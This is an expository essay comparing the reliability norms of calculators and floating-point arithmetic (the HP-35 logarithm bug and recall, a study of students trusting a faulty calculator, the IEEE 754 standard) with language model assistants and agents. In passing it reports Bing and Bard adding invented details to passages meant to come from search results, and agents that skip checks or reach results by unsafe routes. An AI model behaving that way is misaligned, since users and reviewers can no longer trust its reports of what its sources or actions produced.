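# What the reliability norms of calculators and numerical software imply for language model assistants

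## What does it mean for a tool to be reliable?

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language by generating text. A calculator only takes numbers and an operation and returns a result. Over several decades, engineers have developed norms for deciding when to trust calculating machines and the numerical software that does the same work inside larger programs. Makers publish specifications and error limits, test their designs and sometimes prove them correct, list known faults, and occasionally recall a product. Assistants now do many jobs that people used to give to a calculator or a spreadsheet, as well as many that no calculator could do, and it is far from obvious which of these norms can apply to them.

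### A calculator for words

The comparison between language models and calculators is almost as old as ChatGPT. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) argued that too many people were using ChatGPT as a search engine, although a model cannot hold every fact in the text it learned from and will produce a convincing answer regardless. Willison advised pasting in the relevant text and having the model work on that, for example by summarising an essay, extracting facts from an article or rewording a paragraph. The phrase began as advice about what to give the model. Willison never suggested trusting the output as one trusts a calculator's, and told readers to check it.

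Nevertheless, the objections were about the output. Andy Baio pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a model's reply changes a little from run to run. Willison agreed and added this to the post. In December 2023 he added Anthony Bucci's objection that a calculator has a well-defined and narrow set of uses, while chatbots "have an open-ended set of unspecified use cases." Bucci's objection would stand even if a chatbot always gave the same reply to the same input.

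By 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken up the phrase "calculator for words", and linguists were arguing about it. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, gives five reasons against the comparison, two of which bear on reliability. The first is that calculators don't guess or make things up, so entering 888 ÷ 8 gives 111. The second is that calculators only do arithmetic, while chatbots edit novels and act as therapists. Her other three reasons concern labour and natural resources, personal autonomy, and bias against less prestigious forms of English. She also suspects that the comparison suits the companies, because nobody audits a tool they consider neutral. That last point doesn't fit the history of numerical hardware well, since it includes at least one very public recall.

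Eldin Milak, a linguist at Curtin University, defends part of the analogy between calculators and language models in an article that ScienceAlert republished. Language models work out which words tend to occur together, the same regularity that makes "salt and pepper" sound right and "powerful tea" sound wrong. On this view they do calculate, but they calculate how likely a sequence of words is, so a model can calculate correctly and still produce a false sentence.

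*The calculator analogy*, a December 2025 paper about classrooms by the philosophers and ethicists Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides the use of a tool into input, transformation and output. Someone splitting a restaurant bill decides which numbers to add and that the next step is to divide. The calculator does the arithmetic, and the person interprets the result. An assistant can do all three parts, and it delivers the result in polished prose that looks finished. Checking that result also takes more work. A calculator gives a correct result from correct inputs because "its algorithms are deterministic and have been heavily vetted."

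That explanation contains two reasons, and the vetting does nearly all the work. A machine that repeats itself may be repeating a mistake.

### Four properties

A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same complete input. It is *stochastic* if its outputs vary between runs on the same input, according to some probability distribution. The complete input includes the program's settings as well as what the user types. For example, a scientific calculator shows the sine of 30 as 0.5 in degree mode and −0.988 in radian mode.

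Assistants receive a great deal of input that the user did not type. Developers place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user writes. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The chat application also resends the earlier conversation with every new message, because the model keeps no memory of previous requests, as *LLMs are not calculators* (Jackson, 2025) explains. Two people who type the same question therefore often submit different inputs. A developer can also move the randomness into the input. Cohere, which sells language models, accepts a number called a seed with each request, and the same seed in consecutive requests produces the same output. Cohere does not promise that this will last, since an update to the model may break it.

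*Accuracy* is how close results come to the true values, or to values accepted as true. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes this definition from an international standard. The document is part of a risk framework that NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising. For an assistant, the usual measure is cruder, the share of its answers that are correct.

*Reliability* is a broader term, which the same framework defines as the ability "to perform as required, without failure," over a given time and under given conditions. A solar-powered calculator that is accurate whenever it works is still unreliable for use in the dark. Engineers usually express reliability as a probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that this probability requires a definition of failure, a bounded set of operating conditions, and an operational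 profile, meaning the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that test results may no longer apply if someone changes the prompt, the model or a connected piece of software.

"As required" implies a *specification*, a statement fixed in advance of which outputs are correct for each input. If you type 2 + 3 × 4, a calculator that works from left to right shows 20, and one that follows the algebraic order of operations shows 14. Neither is faulty if it does what its manual describes. A specification can also allow more than one output for the same input. A lottery machine is supposed to draw numbers at random, so one that drew the same numbers every week would be faulty even though it was deterministic.

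A tool can have one of these properties without the others. Intel's Pentium processor of the early 1990s divided certain pairs of numbers wrongly, and did so every time. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers uses random choices, yet with twenty independent rounds the chance of passing a composite number is below one in a trillion. A request for a letter of condolence has almost no specification, so two different letters may both be fine, and there is little to measure accuracy against. A question can also have an exact answer while the tool's answers vary. Jackson asked OpenAI's GPT 5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always restores the book to its previous state. It doesn't if the number was already there. In one run, the model missed this case. In another, it found the case, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly claimed would guarantee the property.

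Two systems can be equally accurate but not equally reliable, and a consistency measure from Rabanser and colleagues shows the difference. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A system that always succeeds on the same six tasks in ten and always fails on the other four has a consistency of 1, because every p is 1 or 0. A system that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.2², or 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first system.

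The same researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but their combined reliability score rose only a little. That score covers consistency as well as how well a model copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence comes from two sets of tasks, one with just 26 items, and the researchers chose how to weight the score. They also concede that a system that is always right is automatically consistent, but the reliability of a system that sometimes errs can't be determined from its accuracy alone.

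### How an assistant produces an answer

As Boykis describes it in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, a calculator program converts the typed numbers to binary and applies a fixed procedure for addition. Developers don't write an addition procedure into a language model. If the model completes "2 + 2 =" with 4, it does so because training on a vast amount of text has made 4 by far the most likely continuation.

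The model handles text in units called *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

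Picking the token is the step where chance comes in. The software can always take the most probable one, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding. This is deterministic: the same model and the same context give the same string. It also tends to give generic, repetitive prose, so developers more often *sample*, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score u by τ before computing the probabilities:

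$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next word | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

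As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. At high temperatures, the four words have nearly equal probabilities.

Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a long answer, because each chosen token affects the ones after it. If the most likely token had a 95% chance of being chosen at every step, a hundred-token answer would contain only most likely tokens about six times in a thousand. Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of variation, though real servers usually still produce some because of the hardware's arithmetic. Many recent models do not offer the setting. Rabanser and colleagues found no user-adjustable temperature on the models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic tells developers to leave it out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

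An assistant can also hand part of the work to ordinary software through a *tool call*. The developer describes the available tools in the prompt. When the model generates a request in the agreed format, say to multiply 4,817 by 2,396, the surrounding program runs the calculator and inserts the result, 11,541,532, into the text, and the model continues from there. Willison described the same arrangement with search engines in 2023, and had caught both Bing and Bard, Microsoft's and Google's assistants at the time, adding invented details to passages that should have come entirely from the search results. Although the tool does the multiplication or search, the model still determines whether to call it, what numbers or words to send it and how to report the result.

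An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many such steps, using each result to choose its next action. In one of the test sets that Rabanser and colleagues used, agents play airline staff who can change bookings and issue refunds. Pan and colleagues treat the agent as a closed loop, which can fail even when each output looks plausible, by picking the wrong tool, relying on an out-of-date note, skipping a check or retrying without limit.

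### Which standard should an assistant meet?

Some people would hold assistants to the calculator's standard, which is that the maker should state what the product does and the product should do it every time. Part of the case rests on what users already expect. Renner's *LLMs are a 400-year-long confidence trick* links today's trust in language models to the trust that calculating machines have earned since Schickard and Pascal built theirs about four centuries ago. If people extend that trust to assistants without thinking about it, the makers have some duty to deserve it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent before it goes into service, much as aviation certification aims to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours.

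The same researchers explain why an agent's reliability is hard to measure. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page or instruction, so it has no fixed operational profile, and its environment keeps changing. They would start measuring anyway and refine the definitions as they go, as happened with ordinary software.

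Others think the calculator is the wrong model. Danjou argues in *AI Is a Human Interface Nightmare* that eighty years of machines that return the same output every time have given people the wrong expectations, and that a language model is closer to a human brain that guesses and is sometimes wrong. Jackson says that computers used to need precisely specified tasks, while language models cope with vague and incomplete directions, much as people do. On this view, assistants should be compared with fallible human experts. Voinea and colleagues want students to treat assistants as "fallible partners." Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, listing permitted tools, forbidden actions and points at which it must stop and ask.

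Pan and colleagues limit the comparison. They would restrict the agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account on the network, and they refuse to treat it as accountable for what it does. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so asking a second copy of the model is a poor substitute for asking a second doctor.

The remaining answer is to check the output and care less about what produced it. Jackson gives a classic example from computer science of why checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy a logical formula may mean trying up to 2ᴺ combinations, but checking a proposed solution only requires plugging it in. Similarly, programmers can test generated code, and readers can look up citations. Human reviewers often do this checking already, and Rabanser and colleagues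 credit such review with the wide use of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when no one reviews its work.

Jackson doubts that checking will be enough. Many users won't bother, especially close to a deadline, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out, which is hard to check. Students in Jackson's software course insisted that the framework they had to use lacked certain features, though a Google search would have immediately found them in the public documentation.

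## How did pocket calculators earn trust, and do their users check them?

Before calculators, people who needed a logarithm or a sine looked it up in a book of tables. Clerks calculated the entries by hand and printers set them in type, and either could introduce a wrong digit. Readers did much of the checking. When a reader reported an error, the publisher could print a correction, or erratum, and owners could amend their copies.

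In 1834 the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner described a survey of 40 volumes of tables. According to *Automatic Computation*, an article on Charles Babbage's methods, the survey found more than 3,700 errors that the publishers had already acknowledged. That is an average of over 90 per volume, not counting errors that nobody had noticed. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* explains that the hosts of his lecture tour thought Babbage's calculating engine was too difficult a subject for their audiences, so he used the errors for drama. A long list of errata didn't necessarily mean that a book was less reliable than one without a list, which might just have had less careful readers.

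Babbage had met the problem late in 1821, when he and John Herschel were checking star positions that two sets of clerks had calculated separately. Wherever the results differed, at least one was wrong, though comparing them could not catch a mistake that both sets of clerks had made. As the errors mounted, Babbage wished aloud that a steam engine could do the work, and by June 1822 he had built a small model of a calculating machine, as Collier and MacLachlan recount in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*. He wanted the machine to print its results as well as calculate them, which would eliminate typesetters' mistakes as well as clerks'. Lardner's 1834 article, *The calculating engine*, reviews a letter by Babbage whose title mentions both tasks.

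### The HP-35

In 1972 Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, a scientific calculator that fitted in a shirt pocket and cost $395. It calculated logarithms, exponentials and trigonometric functions at the press of a key. David Cochran, who chose its algorithms and wrote its programs, aimed for ten accurate digits on numbers from 10⁻⁹⁹ to just under 10¹⁰⁰.

The calculator had to work with more than ten digits to get ten right. Computing a sine took eight arithmetic operations on top of the main routine, and rounding errors from each could build up. In *The HP-35 Design*, Cochran (2010) describes using 13 digits: ten for the answer, one for any carry, and two *guard digits*, extra digits kept during a calculation and then dropped. He also adjusted the machine's stored constants to reduce bias in the errors.

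HP published what users could expect. In a companion piece to Whitney, Rodé and Tung's *The 'Powerful Pocketful'* (1972), Cochran gave the accuracy of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots as half a unit in the tenth digit, a promise of the kind that the floating-point standard later made for computers. He had no such simple figure for the other functions. For the exponential he treated all the errors of the calculation as if they were one small error δ in the input:

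$$e^{x+\delta} - e^x \approx \delta e^x$$

He took δ to be about one unit in the tenth digit of x, so if x is 0.7030975114, the answer should be wrong by about 0.0000000002.

The engineers also tested the design before any chips existed. HP simulated the circuits on a computer, with an equation for the output of each logic gate, which saved two or three months over the usual method of wiring up a working model, called a breadboard, from separate components. The simulation was too slow to run the mathematical routines, so the team wrote a coarser one that let them stop a program and step through it to find the problem. Whitney and colleagues also recorded the inputs and outputs of the simulated chips and used these records to test the manufactured chips.

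In the Computer History Museum's *David Cochran Oral History* (2010), Cochran remembers checking the answers by taking "random" numbers such as 46.32162, finding the sine, and comparing it with the National Bureau of Standards' printed tables to the eleventh and twelfth places. Then Fred Terman, Stanford's engineering dean, tried one of the first prototypes. He asked for the tangent of 90 degrees, which Cochran had never tried because 90 wasn't a random number. That tangent has no finite value, and the display started blinking.

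### Why 2.02 became 2

The HP-35's famous fault got through all of this. On early machines, the natural logarithm of 2.02 came out as 0.7030975114, correct to ten digits. Pressing the exponential key should then have returned 2.02, but the display showed 2.

Jacques Laporte, who reconstructed the calculator's programs decades later, traced the cause in *THE BUGS in HP 35 early ROM* (2006). (ROM is read-only memory, the chips that held the programs.) To find eˣ, the HP-35 broke x into logarithms stored in its memory. It subtracted ln 2 as often as it could, then ln 1.1, ln 1.01 and so on, and counted the subtractions of each. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers, so it then rebuilt the answer by multiplying by 2, 1.1, 1.01 and so on, each as many times as it had subtracted that number's logarithm.

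As 2.02 is 2 × 1.01, one subtraction of ln 2 and one of ln 1.01 should have been enough. But the calculator had rounded ln 2.02 to ten digits, while it stored its constants more precisely. After it took away ln 2, the amount left was too small, by a few units in the twelfth decimal place, for it to subtract ln 1.01. It went on to the smaller constants:

| Constant | Subtractions expected | Subtractions made |
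|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ln 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ln 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| ln 1.001 | 0 | 9 |
| ln 1.0001 | 0 | 9 |
| ln 1.00001 | 0 | 5 |

Multiplying all those factors, and allowing for a tiny remainder, still gives 2.02. The error arose during the multiplication, which started with the smallest factor and left the doubling until last. While multiplying by 1.001, the calculator stored only the amount by which the running product exceeded 1, in thousandths, with room for one digit before the decimal point. After eight multiplications, it held 8.991. The ninth should have produced 10.000000005, which needs two digits before the point. The routine was using the next place to the left for a count, so the leading 1 was lost and almost nothing remained. The calculator therefore doubled 1 instead of 1.01.

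HP fixed the error with two instructions that set the last seven digits of the remainder to zero before the multiplying began. The ninth multiplication then gave 9.999999986, which fitted, and the final answer rounded to 2.02. Laporte was astonished that discarding digits improved the result. To make sure, he disabled the two instructions in a simulation of the corrected machine, and it displayed 2 again.

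The error was about a hundred million times larger than Cochran's formula allowed. The formula covered rounding and applied only if the program never ran out of room. Testing was unlikely to find the fault. Hewlett-Packard's *HP-35 Errata*, a card for owners, describes fewer than twenty inputs that trigger it. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers for each power of ten, and trying them all would take about 285 years at one second each, the longest Cochran allowed for any function. Random numbers were also a poor sample of what people type, since someone checking whether a new calculator works is likely to enter round figures such as 90 or 2.02.

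### The letter to owners

HP had probably learned of the fault by autumn 1972. Ron Stevenson, its customer service manager, wrote to HP-35 owners that new memory chips would be ready "sometime after the first of the year," which suggests the letter went out before the new year, although Laporte (2006), in *The "eln(2.02) = 2" bug fully elucidated*, dates the recall to February 1973. In a collectors' thread, *HP35 Red Dot Recall letter* (vk6ti, 2015), one owner describes the errata card that came with the letter, and another has a card that seems to belong to the calculator's return form.

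The card gave the faulty inputs and a maximum error of 1%. It also included a warning that powers such as xʸ could be wrong, since the machine computed them through the exponential, and a workaround, which was to leave off the last digit of the number. Some of the other faults on the card were worse. For example, the arcsine of 0.0002 came out at half its true value. Hewlett-Packard was confident that the card covered the range of errors, but Laporte found that the corrected program also changed how the calculator handled the change-sign key while someone was typing an exponent, which is not on the card.

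According to Laporte, HP had sold about 25,000 machines when the problem was discovered, and owners sent back only about 5,000 for new chips. Nobody seems to have found an HP document with these figures. In *The first sign of HP-35's ln(2.02) bug* (Agajanian, 2022), another collectors' thread, Didier Lachieze uses serial numbers to estimate that HP made at least 77,000 calculators before it corrected the program in January 1973. That fits with Bill Hewlett's recollection, on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's page *HP-35 Handheld Scientific Calculator*, that the company sold 100,000 in the first year. Of the 173 surviving machines from the period whose condition Lachieze knows, 53 have the corrected program, which would suggest about 24,000 repairs. Survivors are hardly a random sample, but on either estimate most owners kept their faulty calculators.

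Many owners may have been right to keep the faulty calculator. One, who worked for Texas Instruments at the time, remembers a certified letter offering a free repair to anyone who couldn't accept the error. Few people ever need e to the power 0.7030975114, and those who did now knew not to rely on the calculator for it.

Texas Instruments later had to make a similar offer. Its *Important Notice for Owners of the TI-30X IIS*, which also covers three other models, explains that certain inputs with several decimal places gave wrong answers. The company halted production, corrected the software and offered replacements until the end of January 2001, although its engineers thought an average user was unlikely to encounter the fault. Users can't judge that claim without knowing which inputs are affected.

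### Do users notice a wrong answer?

An HP-35 owner who had read the card trusted the machine on evidence, because the card stated its accuracy and listed exceptions that anyone could try at the keyboard. Most calculator users have never seen this information. They trust calculators out of habit, because calculators have always seemed to be right. A long run of correct answers is some evidence of reliability, but it is weak evidence about rare inputs, and people may extend the trust it creates to a machine with no record.

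LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested whether students would question a calculator's wrong answers. Students tried out a tutoring program, supposedly under development, whose on-screen calculator gave false answers to certain problems. These answers imitated the results of ordinary typing mistakes and wrongly chosen procedures. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer despite the display or retyped the calculation.

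The first study had 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, half of whom got the faulty calculator. This calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. Some students saw bare arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942, while others had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 would be in 1994. For half the students, answers appeared only after four seconds, which might have encouraged them to estimate the answer in their heads.

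Because so few students had reacted, the researchers raised the error to 120% in the second study, which had 120 students at Texas Tech University. Errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had made no substantial difference in trials with smaller groups. With the larger error, the grandmother's age came out as 114. The researchers also dropped the delay and added two answers that broke basic rules: a negative product of two negative numbers, and a product of two fractions that was greater than 1. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and a small incentive, a $5 gift card for each of twelve students in the top 15% of performers.

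| Calculation | Correct answer | False answer | Suspicious, study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60, then 114 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648, then 1,240 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

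The counts include only students who used the calculator for the problem. When invited to comment at the end, 3% of those with the faulty calculator in the first study said they had been suspicious of it, compared with 39% in the second and 44% in the third. These figures probably leave out some students who were suspicious, because the request was for general feedback and didn't mention the calculator.

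In all three studies, students with higher numeracy (better scores on a separate test of mathematical understanding) were more likely to become suspicious. Concrete wording helped a good deal when the error was 120% but made no detectable difference when it was 15%. The larger error seems to have mattered mainly in the concrete version, since it is easier to doubt that a grandmother is 114 than to doubt the number 114 alone. The delay had no detectable effect.

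The prize didn't make students more suspicious, although those who could win it averaged 16.6 on the numeracy test, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies. This is weak evidence that money makes no difference, because a chance of winning $5 is a small reward and the two averages come from different groups of students. Students also had nothing at stake if they accepted a false answer, whereas someone working out a dose or a mortgage might check more carefully.

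Some errors had nothing to do with the false answers. In the second study, the researchers also asked students for −5.25², a problem on which the calculator worked properly. The square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, but just 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most squared 5.25 correctly and then gave a positive answer.

The students in LaCour and colleagues' study had no history with the calculator and knew only that it belonged to an unfinished program, but all but 3 of the 482 used it at least once. Highly numerate students used it about as readily as the rest, and those who became suspicious over the subtraction problem kept using it on later problems about as often as everyone else. LaCour and colleagues suggest that their results may also apply to spreadsheets, statistical packages and decision aids, and other researchers have since studied how people rely on AI.

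## What does the floating-point standard promise?

HP's accuracy figures for the HP-35 covered only that calculator. Programmers needed a standard that applied across computers, because a program written for one often runs on another. IEEE 754, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, has specified the results of basic arithmetic since 1985, and most processors now follow it.

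The standard covers *floating-point numbers*, the usual way for computers to store quantities that aren't whole numbers. Each number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point, as in scientific notation, where 1,245,000 becomes 1.245 × 10⁶. Most computers use binary digits, or bits, and powers of 2. The exact result of an operation often has too many digits to store, so the computer rounds it.

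### Different machines, different answers

In the 1960s and 1970s each manufacturer chose its own number of digits, base and rounding method. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) mentions machines that worked in base 2, 8, 10, 16 or even 3. On some computers a program could check that a number wasn't zero, divide by it, and still stop with a division-by-zero error. Programmers worked around such quirks by multiplying by 1 at well-chosen points, or by adding 0.5 twice instead of adding 1.

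In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) cites a compound-interest problem to which four types of calculator gave four different answers, ranging from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18. Most users seem to have been unaware of such cases or unconcerned about them. Some specialists defended the machines, arguing that the problems were at fault because a slight change in their data would greatly change the answer.

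William Kahan, a mathematician at Berkeley, looked for these cases and publicised them to press for better arithmetic. His first opportunity came when an HP executive hired him to help design the arithmetic of the company's next calculators. Texas Instruments had questioned the accuracy of HP's calculators, and HP had replied that its rival's were worse.

### Settling on one arithmetic

In 1976 Intel began planning the 8087, a chip that would do floating-point arithmetic alongside its main processors. John Palmer, the engineer in charge, had attended Kahan's lectures as an undergraduate and brought him in as a consultant. Kahan told Severance in a 1998 interview that other Silicon Valley companies were aghast when they heard rumours of the chip. An IEEE committee started work on a common standard in 1977. Hough (2019) writes in *The IEEE Standard 754* that its organisers hoped to get individual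 experts to agree before the products existed, because this looked easier than getting companies to agree afterwards.

The committee considered and rejected a standard loose enough to admit every arithmetic in wide use. Some companies therefore had to either keep their own arithmetic and risk losing customers, or change it and write off years of work.

The choice was between two schemes. One was the arithmetic of the VAX, a popular scientific computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The other came from Kahan, his student Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone of IBM, and was close to what Intel was already building. The main dispute was over *underflow*, which happens when a result is too small for the normal format.

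DEC's machines replaced a result with zero if it was closer to zero than the smallest normal number, which is 2⁻¹²⁶ in the proposed 32-bit format. If x is 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ and y is 2⁻¹²⁶, then x − y is 2⁻¹²⁷, and DEC's method would return 0. A program that checked that x and y were different before dividing by x − y would still divide by zero. Kahan's side proposed *gradual underflow*, which fills the gap between 0 and 2⁻¹²⁶ with numbers that have fewer significant digits. The subtraction then gives exactly 2⁻¹²⁷.

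DEC's supporters replied that these extra numbers could cause errors too, because multiplying one of them by a large number could give an ordinary-looking result with only one valid bit. They also expected gradual underflow to make hardware slower and more complicated. Kahan knew a fast way to implement it but couldn't describe it, because Intel had allowed him to disclose the chip's number formats but not its design. Another of his students, George Taylor, answered that objection by designing a circuit board for DEC's own VAX. DEC then commissioned a study from G. W. Stewart, a prominent error analyst, who reported in 1981 that gradual underflow was right on balance. The committee had already given Kahan's scheme the necessary two-thirds majority in spring 1980, and IEEE approved the standard in March 1985.

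MacKenzie concludes that this arithmetic "had to be negotiated, rather than deduced" from the arithmetic people already used. Each side could produce calculations that the other's scheme handled badly, and neither had a wholly compelling way to prove its own superior. He also quotes Mary Payne of DEC, who pointed out that the committee included almost no mainframe makers or ordinary users and held all but one of its meetings around San Francisco. Once the standard existed, its popularity was self-reinforcing, because programmers wrote software for it, which gave manufacturers a reason to adopt it.

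Kahan remembers the committee as a rare one in which "sleaze did not triumph." He also had support from outside California. IFIP WG 2.5, an international group of numerical software specialists, agreed without dissent to prepare a statement in favour of his scheme. MacKenzie seems right that mathematics alone could not settle the matter, because it could show what each scheme did to a given calculation but not how much speed to give up for a safer subtraction. Still, the committee's location doesn't explain why DEC's own consultant sided with Kahan.

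### The rounding rule

The central rule is *correct rounding*. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, the computer must return the exact result, rounded to fit the format. By default it rounds to the nearest available number, and if two are equally near, it takes the one whose last bit is 0. Each operation then has only one right answer for given inputs, so two chips that follow the rule agree to the last bit.

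The rule also limits the error. *Double precision*, a 64-bit format that is standard in scientific work, has 53 significant bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart, so the nearest one is never more than 2⁻⁵³ away. The gaps double at each power of 2, in step with the numbers, so the same limit on the relative error applies throughout the normal range. If op is one of the four arithmetic operations and fl(a op b) is the computed result, then

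$$\mathrm{fl}(a \;\mathrm{op}\; b) = (a \;\mathrm{op}\; b)(1 + d), \qquad |d| \le 2^{-53} \approx 1.11 \times 10^{-16}$$

The formula assumes that the result neither overflows nor underflows. A result above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ overflows, and the computer returns infinity. Numbers below about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ have fewer significant digits, so the relative error of a multiplication or division can be much larger.

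Correct rounding is a stronger promise than this formula. Kahan (1997), in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, gives the example of the expression x/√(x² + y²), whose exact value never exceeds 1. The formula alone would allow a computed value slightly above 1, but correct rounding rules that out unless a step overflows or underflows.

Many programming languages show the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which looks like a fault. But no binary format can store 0.1 exactly, just as no decimal with a limited number of digits can equal one third. The computer has to store the nearest double-precision number instead. To 20 decimal places, the numbers involved are:

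| Number | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 as stored | 0.10000000000000000555 |
| 0.2 as stored | 0.20000000000000001110 |
| Exact sum of the stored numbers | 0.30000000000000001665 |
| Nearest available number below | 0.29999999999999998890 |
| Nearest available number above | 0.30000000000000004441 |

The exact sum lies halfway between its two neighbours. The computer must return the upper one because its last bit is 0. That moves the result up by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which makes d about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, within the limit. The rest of the excess over 0.3 was already in the inputs. A test of whether the sum equals 0.3 then fails, because the computer stores a typed 0.3 as the lower neighbour.

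### Correct steps, wrong answer

In ordinary arithmetic, moving the brackets in a sum makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it can:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Near 10²⁰, double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 0.1 to 10²⁰, with a relative error of only 10⁻²¹. The subtraction that follows is exact. Both steps on the left are well within the promised accuracy, but the answer is 0 instead of 0.1. The lost 0.1 was tiny compared with 10²⁰, but it is the entire correct answer once 10²⁰ is subtracted.

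The standard can't prevent errors from growing through a program by demanding more of each operation. An addition circuit receives two numbers and no information about what the program will do with their sum. A later operation can be correct for the number it receives even though that number is already slightly wrong. To limit the error of a whole program, someone has to trace the errors through that program and show that later steps don't magnify them too much.

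The standard also specifies what happens when an operation has no ordinary result. Dividing 1 by 0 gives infinity, and dividing 0 by 0 gives NaN ("Not a Number"). By default the computer records the event in a flag and carries on. In Intel's history of the standard, Kahan blames the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 on a programming language that disregarded these defaults. A sensor reading overflowed when the guidance software converted it to an integer. The code that did the conversion was useful only on the launch pad, so carrying on with a wrong value might have done no harm.

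Continuing a calculation after an exception can also hide an error. Boldo and colleagues use the formula x²/√(x³ + 1), which is close to √x for large x. If x is 2⁴⁰⁰, the answer should be about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. But x³ overflows to infinity, so the program divides by infinity and returns 0. Checking the overflow flag would reveal the problem, but Boldo and colleagues describe it as an almost hopeless task to check the flags on modern processors without losing much speed.

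### What the standard leaves open

The standard only recommends correct rounding for most elementary functions, such as sines and logarithms, so two computers that conform to it can give different values for the same sine. Its designers thought a requirement would be too difficult to meet. Libraries that round these functions correctly now exist. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* lists one, CORE-MATH, that covers all but two of the functions in the current C language standard, in single and double precision.

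The standard also leaves the order of operations to the user. In the current edition, IEEE (2019) states that the input data, the sequence of operations and the formats together determine the result. A program that adds a million numbers on several processors may group them differently when the number of processors changes, which may change the last digits of the total. The same effect can alter the scores a language model computes for its next token.

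Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, make further choices. In (a + b) × (c + d), the programmer hasn't specified a format for the two sums, so the compiler chooses one. Older Intel processors rounded results to 64 significant bits and then again to 53. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. In decimal, 3.46 rounds to 3, but rounding it first to 3.5 and then to a whole number, with ties going to the even number, gives 4.

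Another choice concerns the *fused multiply-add*, an instruction that computes a × b + c with a single rounding at the end. It is fast and usually more accurate than separate steps. But Kahan warned that it could upset expressions such as √(q² − pr). If p, q and r are all 0.1, the answer should be 0, and a compiler can get three different results:

| How the program computes q² − pr | Difference | Square root |
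|---|---|---|
| Round both products, then subtract | 0 | 0 |
| Round pr, then fuse q² with the subtraction | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | NaN |
| Round q², then fuse pr with the subtraction | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Every operation in the table is correctly rounded. The fused instruction exposes the tiny rounding error in the other product, and the square root turns it into a much larger error or into NaN ("not a number").

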